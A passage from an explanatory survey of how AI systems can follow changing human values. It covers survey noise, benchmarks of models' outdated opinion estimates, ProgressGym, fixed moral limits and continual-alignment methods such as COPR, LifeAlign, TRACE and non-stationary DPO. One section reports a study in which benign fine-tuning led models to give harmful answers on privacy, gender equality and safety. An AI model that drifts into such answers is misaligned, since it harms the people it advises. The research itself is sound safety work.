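People often work out what they think by making choices, which is one reason to favour the later preference. After 300 comparisons she may have concluded that family size shouldn't decide who lives. The later preference is also her current view, and a system needs a good reason to override it in favour of an old one. Some training methods favour later preferences by giving recent choices more weight.

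But she may be tired. Looking at one feature is quicker than weighing eight, and somebody who wants to finish a survey will find shortcuts. If so, the earlier preference is the better guide, because she formed it while she was still considering all eight. The later preference is also suspect if an AI system helped to produce it.

Averaging her answers makes most sense if she has a settled disposition in Kiley and Vaisey's sense. Each answer is then her real view plus some temporary influence, and the influences tend to cancel out over many answers. But if she has changed her mind, averaging gives children about half the weight they used to have, a policy she may never have held.

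The remaining possibility is that she has no firm preference yet. Her answers then can't reveal one, so it is sensible to show her more cases, or to point out her inconsistencies and let her think. The risk is that a developer who can declare people's stated views unformed can also keep asking until they give the answer the developer prefers.

Choices alone can't distinguish a change of values from noise, since fatigue and a considered change of mind can produce the same 300 answers. Knowing people's reasons would help. Keswani and colleagues asked the people who finished all five sessions to rank the features and describe their strategy, but only at the end, so there is no earlier account to compare. A researcher can also show someone two of her conflicting answers and ask which she stands by. Checking whether the change lasts is easiest, because it takes only one more session after a proper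 rest. A system meant to follow current values should probably default to the later preference if it has lasted and the person endorses it when she sees both. Researchers need to ask the extra questions only of people whose answers conflict.

### Asking a language model instead

All this takes time and money. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how opinion has changed, so a much cheaper option would be to ask one what people in Brazil think about divorce this year and how that has changed since 2010. Two studies from 2026 tested whether models can answer such questions accurately.

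Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models' estimates with results from the World Values Survey, which has repeated many of the same questions across the world since 1981. They used 40 countries that had at least three surveys between about 1999 and 2023. For ten standard questions, they asked each model to estimate what percentage of a country's people would choose each answer. They then plotted the real and estimated answers on two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to a concern with self-expression.

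The models were good at placing countries. Their average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 units, on a map where a typical country lies 0.40 units from the centre. They were much worse at matching the right year. When the prompt named no year, the survey that best matched a model's answer was older than the country's latest survey by 7.0 years on average for Claude Opus 4.8, 6.0 for GPT-5.5, 4.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 4.5 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A developer can't correct for this lag by adding five or six years. The best match can never be newer than the latest survey, so random errors as well as outdated knowledge increase the average lag.

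The models also underestimated change in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, where the median estimate covered between 45 and 68 per cent of the real distance. In the four countries that had barely moved, every model overestimated the change. Six countries had reversed course at some point, which gave 24 chances for a model to reproduce a reversal. The models produced a sharp turn at the right time in seven of these cases, and covered at least half the real distance in only four of those seven.

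Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, tested single questions instead of positions on a map. Their benchmark has 10,360 pairs, each with the same question in the same country in an earlier and a later year, from 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Six models estimated the answers for both years. Before scoring each model, the researchers excluded the quarter of questions and countries it knew least about. Where opinion had moved, both of a model's estimates were closer to the real answers from just one of the two years in 80 to 87 per cent of cases, as if opinion had stayed the same. Each estimate was closer to the real answers from its own year in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases.

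Adding a date to the prompt helped little in either study. In *ChronoCulture*, it improved some estimates and worsened a similar number, though naming the older year helped where opinion had changed most. When the prompt gave no date, the newest survey was the best match in only 46 to 48 per cent of cases.

A model's answers can match the latest survey best on average while matching an older one better for many individual countries. An earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest of three rounds of the World Values Survey better than the previous two. It used 75 questions and only those countries whose opinions each model already matched well. Daryani and colleagues found the same when they averaged over countries. When they looked at each country separately, however, the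 latest survey was the best match for only 36 per cent of countries with Claude and about 57 per cent with Gemini and Qwen.

A model's estimates would also be an unreliable way to detect a change in values. The models in *ChronoCulture* predicted a noticeable change in 30 to 36 per cent of cases where opinion had hardly moved. When opinion had shifted strongly, they got the direction right only about half the time on democracy and social inequality, compared with 82 to 94 per cent on family and life priorities. Newer models may estimate past changes better, but their training data can't include changes that happen after it ends, which are the ones a developer wants to detect.

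### A test for drift

So the developer has to survey people in a way that separates real changes in values from noise. Suppose a city runs an AI assistant for its residents. In 2026 the city asks 1,000 people 20 yes-or-no questions, and in 2029 it asks 1,000 others the same questions, in the same words and order. The figures that follow are illustrative.

The city first needs a noise floor, the amount of difference it should expect when nothing has changed. It can measure this by repeating the 2026 survey four weeks later with a fresh sample. With 1,000 people in each round, chance alone produces a difference of more than about 4.4 points on a question one time in 20, so one of the 20 questions will probably exceed that. If the largest difference between the two runs is 5 points, the city can use 5 as its floor. The researchers in the two 2026 studies had to choose their thresholds. Saha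 and colleagues, for example, treated opinion as stable if it moved by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Next, the city weights each sample to match its population. It also puts some questions to the same people twice, a few days apart, because inconsistent answers pull every result towards 50 per cent. If a share *s* of residents really favour a proposal, and everyone answers against their own view with probability *e*, the survey will record a share *p*:

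$$p = s(1-e) + (1-s)e, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{p - e}{1 - 2e}$$

Two answers from the same person to the same question disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 32 per cent of repeated answers disagree, *e* is 0.2, and if about 11 per cent disagree, *e* is 0.06. These values match the ends of the range in the kidney study.

In this example *e* is 0.06, except for the 2029 question about street lights, when residents hurried and it rose to 0.2. The 2026 sample already matches the population.

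| Share in favour | 2026 | 2029 | 2029, weighted | Real view, 2026 | Real view, 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More car-free streets | 60% | 45% | 47% | 61% | 47% |
| Later closing time for bars | 58% | 66% | 60% | 59% | 61% |
| Dimmer street lights | 76% | 68% | 68% | 80% | 80% |

Answers to all three questions shifted by more than 5 points in the raw results. The 2029 sample had too many young people, which explains most of the apparent shift on bars, and hurried answers explain the apparent shift on street lights. Only opinion on car-free streets has really changed, and the city should ask about it again a few months later to check that the change has lasted. Correcting for inconsistency increases sampling error. Dividing by 0.6, as for street lights in 2029, makes that year's error about 1.7 times as large. The correction also assumes that everyone has a real view from which their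 inconsistent answers depart.

The comparison should always be with the survey used for the last update, not the most recent previous survey. If the city had tracked same-sex marriage year by year from 2022, no single year's change would have passed its floor, although the total change did. The comparison should also cover the shares for every answer, because the most popular answer can stay the same while the shares shift a lot. Saha and colleagues report that in Bangladesh the share who thought army rule was a very bad way to govern fell from 70.1 per cent in 1996 to 38.9 per cent in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer.

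A pluralistic system needs the same test for each group, and the results are noisier for small groups. For a group with 100 people in each sample, chance can produce a difference of about 14 points. To detect a smaller change, the city would have to recruit extra members of small groups.

The city can save money by starting with a preliminary round of 250 people, which costs a quarter as much as a full round. Chance could then produce differences of up to about 7 points from the 2026 results, which came from 1,000 people. The smaller round is still precise enough to detect the change of opinion on car-free streets.

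## Following value change or predicting moral progress

In the city example, support for more car-free streets fell from 61 to 47 per cent between 2026 and 2029. Adaptive pluralistic alignment would update the assistant to reflect the 47 per cent. A more ambitious developer might anticipate further change. If support keeps falling at the same rate, it will reach 33 per cent in 2032, and she could build the assistant around that figure in advance. Or she might decide that residents are making a mistake their grandchildren will regret, and build the assistant around the values she expects the grandchildren to hold.

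Progress alignment is the systematic version of that last idea. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *ProgressGym* for methods that learn from historical data how moral progress happens and then apply it. They use "moral progress" to mean improvement in a society's moral beliefs and practices, such as the abolition of slavery. They propose progress alignment as a remedy for value lock-in.

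### A formal model of changing values

Qiu and colleagues treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts repeatedly without seeing the true state of the world. It has six parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the city example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of human values | What residents really think |
| *A* | The actions open to the AI | What the assistant tells or asks residents |
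| *T* | The probability of moving from one state of values to another after a given action | How views in 2029 depend on views in 2026 and on what the assistant said |
| Ω | The possible observations | Survey answers |
| *O* | The probability of each observation, given people's values and the AI's action | The chance that a resident who favours car-free streets says so |
| *U* | A score for the whole sequence of states and actions | How well the assistant has done over the years |

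At each step, values move to a new state, the AI acts, and it sees some evidence of what people now value:

$$s_{n+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_n, a_n), \qquad \omega_{n+1} \sim O(\cdot \mid s_{n+1}, a_{n+1})$$

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random according to". *O* accounts for survey noise. For example, if residents answer against their own view 6 per cent of the time, *O* gives a supporter of car-free streets a 94 per cent chance of saying yes. *T* covers whatever drives moral change, and *U* represents what the researcher counts as success. Since the model does not specify *T* or *U*, it can describe both following value change and predicting moral progress. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of alignment research, uses the same six parts to describe adaptation to evolving values in general.

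### Stand-ins for nine centuries

People from past centuries can't be surveyed, so Qiu and colleagues built language models to stand in for them. They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they continued pretraining two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on text from that century, which produced 18 models. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 examples chosen to fit any period and express no moral view.

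To compare values, they put 5,104 multiple-choice questions to a model. In one, a student who has missed a graded assignment can accept the consequences or tell the professor about a family tragedy. They then reduce the model's answers to 19 numbers, which cover moral rules such as honesty, broader values such as loyalty to one's group, and worldviews from traditional to postmodern.

The resemblance between two models is the cosine similarity of their 19 numbers. It is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, and it cannot fall below 0 when all the numbers are positive. It can be high even when priorities differ sharply. If one society scores 0.8 on loyalty and 0.4 on fairness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.8, their priorities are reversed but their similarity is still 0.8.

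### Follow, Predict and Coevolve

ProgressGym, the software built on these materials, includes three tasks. Each task moves forward one century at a time, and at each step an AI model queries the historical model for that century and learns from its responses.

In the Follow task, the AI model has to match the values of the current century. With $\hat{s}_n$ for the historical model of century *n*, $\theta_n$ for the AI model after its update, and φ for the conversion into 19 numbers, the score is

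$$U_{\text{Follow}} = \sum_n \text{sim}\big(\phi(\hat{s}_n), \phi(\theta_n)\big)$$

A perfect follower scores 8.

The Predict task supplies the same information but rewards resemblance to later centuries:

$$U_{\text{Predict}} = \sum_n \sum_m \max_{k \ge m} \text{sim}\big(\phi(\hat{s}_k), \phi(\theta_n)\big)$$

For each century *m*, the formula takes the AI model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up these values. With only three centuries, a model with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, from earliest to latest, scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5, or 2.0. A model with 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.9 three times, or 2.7. The maximum score on the full task is 45.

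In the Follow and Predict tasks, history is fixed, so the AI model cannot change the next century. In the Coevolve task, its answers also influence the simulated humans, and the score depends on how closely those humans come to resemble later centuries.

Follow is the closest of the three to adaptive pluralistic alignment, because the system has to catch up with new preferences as they arrive. Freedman names ProgressGym as the closest earlier work she knows of. But Follow isn't pluralistic, since a single model represents everyone alive in a century, and it doesn't account for the burden of updating. Qiu and colleagues regard following as a minimum that keeps an AI system from falling too far behind but still tends to reinforce the status quo.

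### Repeating the latest answer or extending the trend

They tested two families of algorithms. Lifelong algorithms apply ordinary RLHF or DPO at each step, using that century's preferences. The iterative version starts each step from the previous century's finetuned model, while the independent version starts from the original model. Both versions require repeated finetuning, whose cost adaptive pluralistic alignment is meant to avoid.

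Extrapolative algorithms first estimate what people will prefer in a later century, then train on the estimate. They work on the preference labels themselves. For a given pair of answers, the label is +1 if the historical model prefers answer A and −1 if it prefers answer B. With $y_n$ as the latest label, the estimate for the next century is

$$\text{first order: } 2y_n - y_{n-1} \qquad\qquad \text{second order: } 3y_n - 3y_{n-1} + y_{n-2}$$

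First-order extrapolation extends a straight line through the last two labels, and second-order extrapolation extends a curve through the last three. Suppose the labels are −1, −1 and +1, meaning people have just switched to answer A. The first-order estimate is 2 + 1, or 3, and the second-order estimate is 3 + 3 − 1, or 5. The sign gives the predicted preference, and the size gives its strength. The training data then includes that comparison three times under the first-order method or five times under the second-order method, with five as the maximum.

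| Last three labels | First order, one century ahead | Second order, one century ahead | Second order, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, +1 | +3 | +5 | +11 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | −1 | −5 |
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −3 | −5 | −11 |

In the second row, people changed their minds and then kept their new view for a century. Second-order extrapolation treats the slowdown as the start of a reversal and wrongly predicts that they will change back.

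These formulas follow the paper's extrapolation theorem. The paper's main text defines the order one step lower, so first-order extrapolation there would only repeat the latest label, as the lifelong method does.

### What the benchmark found

The table gives scores for the independent versions, the only ones that Qiu and colleagues tried on all three tasks.

| Method | Follow (max. 8), RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict (max. 45), RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve (max. 45), RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
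|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| First order, one century ahead | 6.2 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 | failed | 36.5 |
| Second order, two centuries ahead | 6.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 | failed | 39.0 |

The lifelong method is best in three columns and second-order extrapolation is best in the other three. First-order extrapolation is not the best in any column, which Qiu and colleagues take as a sign that moral progress is too complicated for simple trend lines.

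The large gaps are all in the RLHF columns, and they probably have little to do with forecasting. Repeated training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions. In Follow and Predict, a century in which that happened scored zero, and in Coevolve the whole run failed. That would explain why a method designed for prediction did best at following, which is the oddest result. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to second-order extrapolation being more stable.

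With DPO, training was steadier and the lifelong method beat both kinds of extrapolation at Predict, the task designed for forecasters. The 39.0 in Coevolve is the only result that favours forecasting, and the paper reports no margin of error. It also reports no score for a model that never updates, which might also have done well because the similarity measure is so loose.

Qiu and colleagues describe the algorithms as initial attempts. They had the resources to run the benchmark only on the smaller historical models, and they warn that these may not capture the values of their time. More than 99 per cent of the text is in English, and the mix of sources changes from century to century. When they asked the larger 13th-century model about God and the king, its answer was that in many monarchies the king "is often considered to be appointed by God". A 13th-century believer would have stated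 this as fact, rather than describing it as a belief the way a modern encyclopedia might. Llama 3 was trained on modern internet text before any medieval text, and a little further training seems not to have erased what it had learned.

Newer historical models avoid the problem because they are trained without modern text. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion weights from scratch on text from before 1913. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, used a larger model called Talkie, whose training text ends in 1930. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese. These models would be better material for a benchmark like ProgressGym. But as Yakura and colleagues warn, a conversation with such a model does not establish what people of the period believed, because the written record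 is partial and unevenly preserved.

### The case for following

The argument for following value change starts from the fact that a developer can ask people what they value now but can only guess what they will value in twenty years. Real changes in current values are hard to separate from noise, but predictions have a further problem, because trends that look solid can reverse. A straight line through Gallup's 1996 and 2022 figures for support for same-sex marriage reaches about 78 per cent in 2026, which is 13 points too high. A developer who had kept the 2022 figure would have been 6 points out.

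Following value change also needs no theory of moral progress. Predicting progress, and not just change, requires saying what would count as an improvement. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines moral progress as better performance relative to a fixed moral objective, so somebody has to choose the objective first. ProgressGym's scores avoid that choice by treating later values as better. The Predict score assumes that the 20th century improved on the 19th in every respect that the 19 numbers measure, although Qiu and colleagues never say which values should win and call their approach value-neutral on the grounds that it makes no assumption about the direction of progress.

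Public opinion about what counts as moral progress is a weak basis for choosing an AI system's values, because people's impressions of moral history can change a lot in under half an hour. Yakura and colleagues asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much people value being kind, honest, nice and good. The participants rated people of a hundred years ago higher than people today, although repeated surveys show little sign of such a decline. About half of them then talked with Talkie and tried to predict its moral judgments, in sessions that typically lasted 22 minutes. Their gap went from 0.80 points in favour of the past to 0.07 in favour of the present. The gap hardly changed among those who did the same with a modern model.

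A developer who follows value change still needs some theory, because she has to decide whose views count and which form of pluralism to aim for. These are moral choices, but she can make them without predicting moral progress.

The final premise is that following value change works in either direction of time, which lets Freedman test her pipeline on simulated people from the past. This is a limited advantage over forecasting, because forecasts can also be tested on history by hiding the later centuries from the algorithm, as ProgressGym does. Following does allow more tests on the same data. Nine centuries provide 72 ordered pairs on which to try an update, but only one sequence for a forecaster to learn from. However, a successful update to 16th-century values shows only that the mechanism works, not that the questions will still be the right ones in 2040.

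### The case against following

A system that follows present values perfectly will also reproduce their flaws. If people now do something that later generations will find appalling, the system will present it as normal until people change their minds without its help. Value lock-in could even slow that change, and *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) reports early evidence of a feedback loop between language models and their users that could cause lock-in.

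A system that follows value change also doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. It records growing concern for a group of people and growing contempt for them in the same way, as a shift in the figures.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects on more philosophical grounds that retraining on new preferences changes a system's values but leaves the system treating them as a target to optimise, when it ought to be able to revise the concepts behind them. A practical form of this problem is that questions become outdated. A set written in 1956 would not have mentioned sexual harassment, a term that came into use only in the 1970s. Forecasting has the same problem, since a trend line can only extend answers to questions people have already asked. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that new moral concepts are a basic difficulty for their approach, and suggest that AI systems capable of moral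 philosophy might help.

### Two test cases

Slavery, the standard example of a moral blind spot, is the strongest evidence against building AI systems that follow value change. If a developer had built such a system in the United States in the 18th century, the preference labels for the 17th and 18th centuries would have favored answers that did not condemn slavery, so the system would have condoned it until opinion changed.

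But extrapolating from the same labels would have done no better. Given a run of −1s, both formulas predict another −1, so neither would have predicted abolition. Once the 19th century's label became +1, both would have predicted even stronger opposition to slavery. By the end of the 20th century, with labels of −1, +1 and +1, the second-order formula would have predicted that people would favour slavery again.

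A forecaster would have needed to notice the abolitionists while they were still a minority, which is possible with data on the share of people holding each view but not with a single label for the whole population. If the share opposed to slavery had grown from 5 to 10 to 20 per cent (invented figures), first-order extrapolation would have given 30 per cent for the next period and second-order extrapolation 35. A pluralistic follower would already have recorded those shares. An Overton-pluralistic follower would also have presented the abolitionist case as reasonable long before it won, so it would have obstructed reform less than a system with one pooled standard.

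The survey results also depend on whom the developer asks. In 1860, enslaved people made up more than half the population of South Carolina. A follower that surveyed only voters there would have found strong support for slavery, which a fair sample of everybody would surely not have shown. So part of the blind spot came from choosing the wrong population, and a developer can correct that without predicting the future. But the correction fails for those whom nobody can survey. If our treatment of animals is a moral disaster, for example, no sample of living humans will represent the victims.

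Societies sometimes turn against a minority. In Germany in 1933, Jews were less than 1 per cent of the population, and two years later the Nazi government stripped them of citizenship. Suppose that in a similar country, support for a small minority's equal rights falls from 80 to 60 to 40 per cent in three successive surveys. An assistant that follows value change would track the fall, and if it gave the majority's answer, it would argue against equal rights after the third survey. Including everyone in the survey wouldn't help this time, because the minority is too small to affect the result. The survey might also exaggerate the change, since people living under a repressive government may hide their real opinions.

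Simple forecasting makes this case worse. Both formulas put the next figure at 20 per cent, so a system aligned to the forecast would move towards persecution one step before society did. ProgressGym's Predict score would also reward a model for resembling the most hostile period, because that period came last. Only a progress-alignment method with a standard of improvement independent of the trend could identify the fall as a regression. Slow updating would have been a fault during abolition, but here it protects against following society into persecution.

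It is seldom clear whether a real shift in values is moral progress. When support for same-sex marriage falls by 6 points in four years, some Americans see a regression and others a correction. A system that follows value change can report the drop without deciding who is right, but a system aligned to moral progress has to decide which it is.

### Fixed limits and who sets them

A developer can accept most of the case for following value change and still exempt some values from it. The assistant's answers on car-free streets would follow the surveys, but no survey result could make it help deprive a group of its legal rights. If a survey found that only 40 per cent of people supported equal rights, the assistant would report that figure but refuse to help draft a law that takes those rights away.

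One possible source for the limits is accepted norms of ethical behaviour. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) proposes built-in guardrails that teach an AI system to reject requests that violate these norms. Such guardrails would stop a good deal of ordinary misuse, but accepted norms change in both test cases. Guardrails based on them would have permitted slavery in 1750 and would weaken as a society turned against its minority. To help against a regression, a limit has to stay fixed when the norms change.

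Constitutions show how fixed limits on value change can go wrong. Germany's Basic Law of 1949, written with the Nazi period in mind, places the protection of human dignity beyond amendment. The United States Constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any amendment to that clause until the same year. Both provisions were meant to protect something from later majorities. Such a limit is a small, deliberate value lock-in, and how good it is depends on the people who choose it.

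Appealing to moral truth doesn't remove the need for someone to choose. *The Specification Trap* points out that even if objective moral facts exist, realist theories disagree radically about what they are.

A compromise is to make some commitments hard to change instead of impossible. For instance, the system might drop a protection only if two-thirds of the population and a majority of the affected group agree in several surveys in a row. This works well for the persecuted minority, because its members would refuse. But slaveholders would have claimed to be an affected group too and demanded a veto over abolition. Rejecting their claim requires judging that losing one's freedom is a different kind of loss from losing a slave, and that judgment can't come from a survey procedure.

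So a developer who follows society's values must still make some moral decisions of her own. It is probably most defensible to keep these few and publish them separately from the values that the surveys update. Users could then see which of the system's commitments come from the public and which from the developer, and object to the developer's.

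## Updating by further training, written rules or reweighted objectives

Once the city has confirmed that opinion on car-free streets has changed, and has decided which of its assistant's commitments to keep fixed, a developer has to update the assistant. She can train the model further, which changes its weights. She can leave the weights alone and edit written rules that the model reads. Or, if she planned for change from the start, she can change the balance among objectives she has already trained the system to pursue.

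### How further training causes forgetting

The most direct option is to collect new comparisons and run RLHF or DPO again, starting from the current model. But the weights that produce the assistant's answers about car-free streets also produce its grammar, its arithmetic and its refusal to help with crimes. Training adjusts these weights only to reduce errors on the new data, so it can damage abilities that the new data doesn't test, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

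The forgetting rate is the average drop from a model's best score on each earlier task to its final score on that task. A model that scored 80 on legal questions and then 50 after learning medicine has forgotten 30 points. Chen and colleagues tested seven methods on T5-Large, an older and fairly small language model. Plain training on one task after another had an average forgetting rate of 40 points. A method that confines each task's changes to directions that earlier tasks did not use reduced this to 9.

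The order of the tasks also affected the results. On one benchmark, plain training had an average final score of 34 with the tasks in one order and 56 in another. A developer who updates a model as society's values change can't choose the order of the changes, so she needs a method that is less sensitive to order.

*COPR* (2024, first released in 2023) was an early attempt to limit how much models forget human preferences. The existing alternative, retraining on all the old and new data together, took a great deal of computing. COPR first turns people's ranking of several answers into evenly spaced scores. With two answers, the preferred one gets +0.5 and the other −0.5. It then calculates how often the model should give each answer, using the formula from Rafailov and colleagues that balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the current model. If the model now gives the two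 answers equally often and β is 1, the target is 73 per cent for the preferred answer and 27 per cent for the other. DPO has no such target and tends to push the preferred answer towards 100 per cent.

When the next batch of preferences arrives, COPR trains the model towards new targets. On a stored sample of old prompts, the model must also stay about as close to the old targets as it was before the update. If it drifts further away, COPR automatically raises the penalty for drifting.

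*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines several protections. It mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into each round of training. It also multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the recorded preference, so comparisons the model already gets right count for less. The factor is 0.81 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.9. Finally, it edits the finished update before adding it to the model, removing minor components as probable noise and halving the part that overlaps with earlier updates.

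Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on six datasets in sequence, covering qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. A judging model scored it 57.4 per cent on average across the six, compared with 39.7 for plain sequential training and 57.0 for a model trained on all six at once. Scores on earlier tasks rose slightly as the model learned later ones, but fell by 9 points under plain sequential training.

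### Old skills and old values

Chen and colleagues put methods of this type into a single formula, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda R - \gamma M$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the model's error on current preferences. *R*, the retention term, measures how far the model has moved from its earlier versions, and λ is the weight on *R*. *M* is an optional term that rewards the model for using stored records of past preferences.

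The trouble for adaptive pluralistic alignment is that *R* protects old values as well as old skills. In the housing co-operative, support for allowing dogs fell from 60 to 45 per cent. Take a simple version of the formula in which the error and the retention term are both squared differences and there is no *M*. The assistant will then report support of

$$\frac{45 + 60\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With λ at 1, the assistant estimates that 52.5 per cent of members want dogs, which is still a majority. With λ at 0.25, the estimate is 48 per cent, which is too high but correctly below half. Only a λ of 0 gives the correct figure of 45 per cent, and that leaves the model's skills unprotected.

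The same thing happens in COPR and LifeAlign. Suppose COPR has trained a model to give one answer 73 per cent of the time, and people then reverse their preference. COPR's formula starts from the current model, so the new target is only 50–50. If the old comparison is in the stored sample, the constraint pulls the model back towards 73 per cent. LifeAlign would halve an update that exactly undid an earlier one, because the new update would overlap entirely with the old.

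This is by design, since LifeAlign's stated goal is for the model to do well on every past set of preferences as well as the current one. That goal makes sense if the model learned politeness last year and medical caution this year, but it is impossible to meet if both sets of preferences answer the same question differently. None of the six datasets was an updated version of another, so the good results provide little evidence about how LifeAlign would handle a change of values.

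Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting, in which good behaviour decays, from conflict between norms, and find that most methods address only forgetting. They suggest keeping safety constraints in a frozen part of the model and other preferences in small modules that can change. The city could do this fairly easily, since it has already separated its fixed commitments from the values its surveys update.

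### Retaining only what still applies

TRACE, the method that re-evaluates old comparisons under a new written policy, offers another solution by applying its retention penalty only to comparisons whose preferred answer still complies with that policy. *TRACE* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of removing parts of the method, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Answers that comply with the new policy | Score on a general knowledge test |
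|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.7% | 70.2 |
| Without the retention penalty | 71.5% | 64.1 |
| Without sorting the comparisons | 58.1% | 70.2 |
| Without weighting them by impact | 62.8% | 69.5 |

The retention penalty preserved six points of general knowledge and reduced compliance by less than one point. This is a much better trade-off than in the co-operative example, because the penalty no longer preserves the values that have changed.

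Sorting matters because when the answer people preferred breaks the new policy, the one they rejected may be wrong too. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this the false dichotomy problem. Suppose the old policy told a model never to discuss mental health, and annotators preferred a polite refusal to a rude one. If the new policy calls for helpful advice, reversing the preference would teach the model to be rude.

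TRACE uses impact weights to focus training on the comparisons that matter most. For each comparison, it calculates the direction in which correcting it would move the model's parameters, and compares this with the direction that would improve overall compliance. A comparison gets more weight the more closely the two directions match, and none if they are opposite.

Even so, about three answers in ten broke the new policy, and the same kind of automatic checker that had sorted the comparisons also judged compliance. Scores on a test of common-sense reasoning fell by about three points. The method also needs many old comparisons. Compliance was 55.9 per cent with 5,000 of them instead of 20,000.

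### Discounting older comparisons

If a developer has no written policy but knows when people made each comparison, she can give the older ones less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a method called non-stationary DPO. It multiplies each comparison's contribution to the DPO loss by

$$\gamma^{\,T-t-1}$$

where *T* is the current period, *t* is the period in which someone made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. For a comparison one period old, the exponent is 0 and the weight is 1. For one that is ten periods old, the weight is γ⁹. With γ at 0.95, that comes to 0.63, so sixteen old comparisons count about as much as ten recent ones. With γ at 0.7 it is 0.04, and it takes 25 old comparisons to match a single recent one.

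Discounting older comparisons reduces the effective amount of data. If there are 100 periods with the same number of comparisons in each, a γ of 0.95 gives them a total weight equal to about 20 undiscounted periods. A lower γ allows faster adaptation to change but reduces the effective amount of data further.

Son and colleagues first tested non-stationary DPO on artificial data, in which preferences stayed constant for 33 periods, shifted gradually for 33 and then stayed constant again. Ordinary DPO did worst at predicting preferences in period 101. Non-stationary DPO did clearly better, and so did a sliding window, which ignores all data before a cut-off date. The jury in the APA pipeline also uses a sliding window. Non-stationary DPO and the sliding window reached similar accuracy, but the sliding window needed more training steps, even when it covered exactly the last, stable stretch.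 The final accuracy of non-stationary DPO hardly changed when γ was varied between 0.5 and 0.9.

They then used Llama 2 7B to compare non-stationary DPO with ordinary DPO, without the sliding window. In one test, answers to opinion questions shifted gradually over 100 periods from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. Non-stationary DPO predicted more than 60 per cent of the final preferences correctly, against about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt made no real difference to ordinary DPO. In other tests, the preferences switched abruptly from one reward model's to another's. Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch was recent and reversed most comparisons. When preferences stayed the same, the two methods did equally well.

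All the drift in these experiments was simulated, so they don't show how well the method would work on comparisons people made years apart. In some of them, Son and colleagues also set γ using the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't know. Because a single γ applies to every subject, the method discounts an old judgment that an answer was clearly written as heavily as an old judgment about marriage, although only the second is likely to be out of date. If the newest annotators are younger than the earlier ones, discounting older judgments will also exaggerate the effect of the age difference.

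Non-stationary DPO, COPR, LifeAlign and TRACE each train one model on comparisons pooled from many people. They can update the model to match the majority's current preference, but they don't record who disagrees with it.

### Side effects in other contexts

Further training can also change behaviour that the developer did not mean to change, even if every new example is harmless. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on advice that was right in its own context, then asked them about contexts where the same advice would be wrong. For example, one set of training examples encouraged scientists to keep and share research data, and the test questions were about app users' personal data. Another model judged the answers.

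| Training examples | Test questions | Bad answers before | Bad answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Equality between men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The ranges cover the four models. Bakman and colleagues call the effect context confusion and attribute it to how models represent questions internally. Questions with a similar structure have similar representations, so training that changes a model's response to one also changes its responses to others like it.

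The damage was easy to miss because it was narrow, and three broader tests of alignment showed little change. Mixing in general safety examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the new training examples four to one. Adding good examples from the affected subject did help, but a developer has to know which subject that is.

The researchers built the training examples and test questions to resemble each other, so the figures show how large the effect can be, not how common it is. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, and the researchers also found it in an existing public dataset. The city should therefore test its assistant on related subjects after an update. Comparisons that teach the assistant to put drivers' access first when discussing street closures might lead it to do the same when a parent asks about speed limits near a school.

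### Rules that the model looks up

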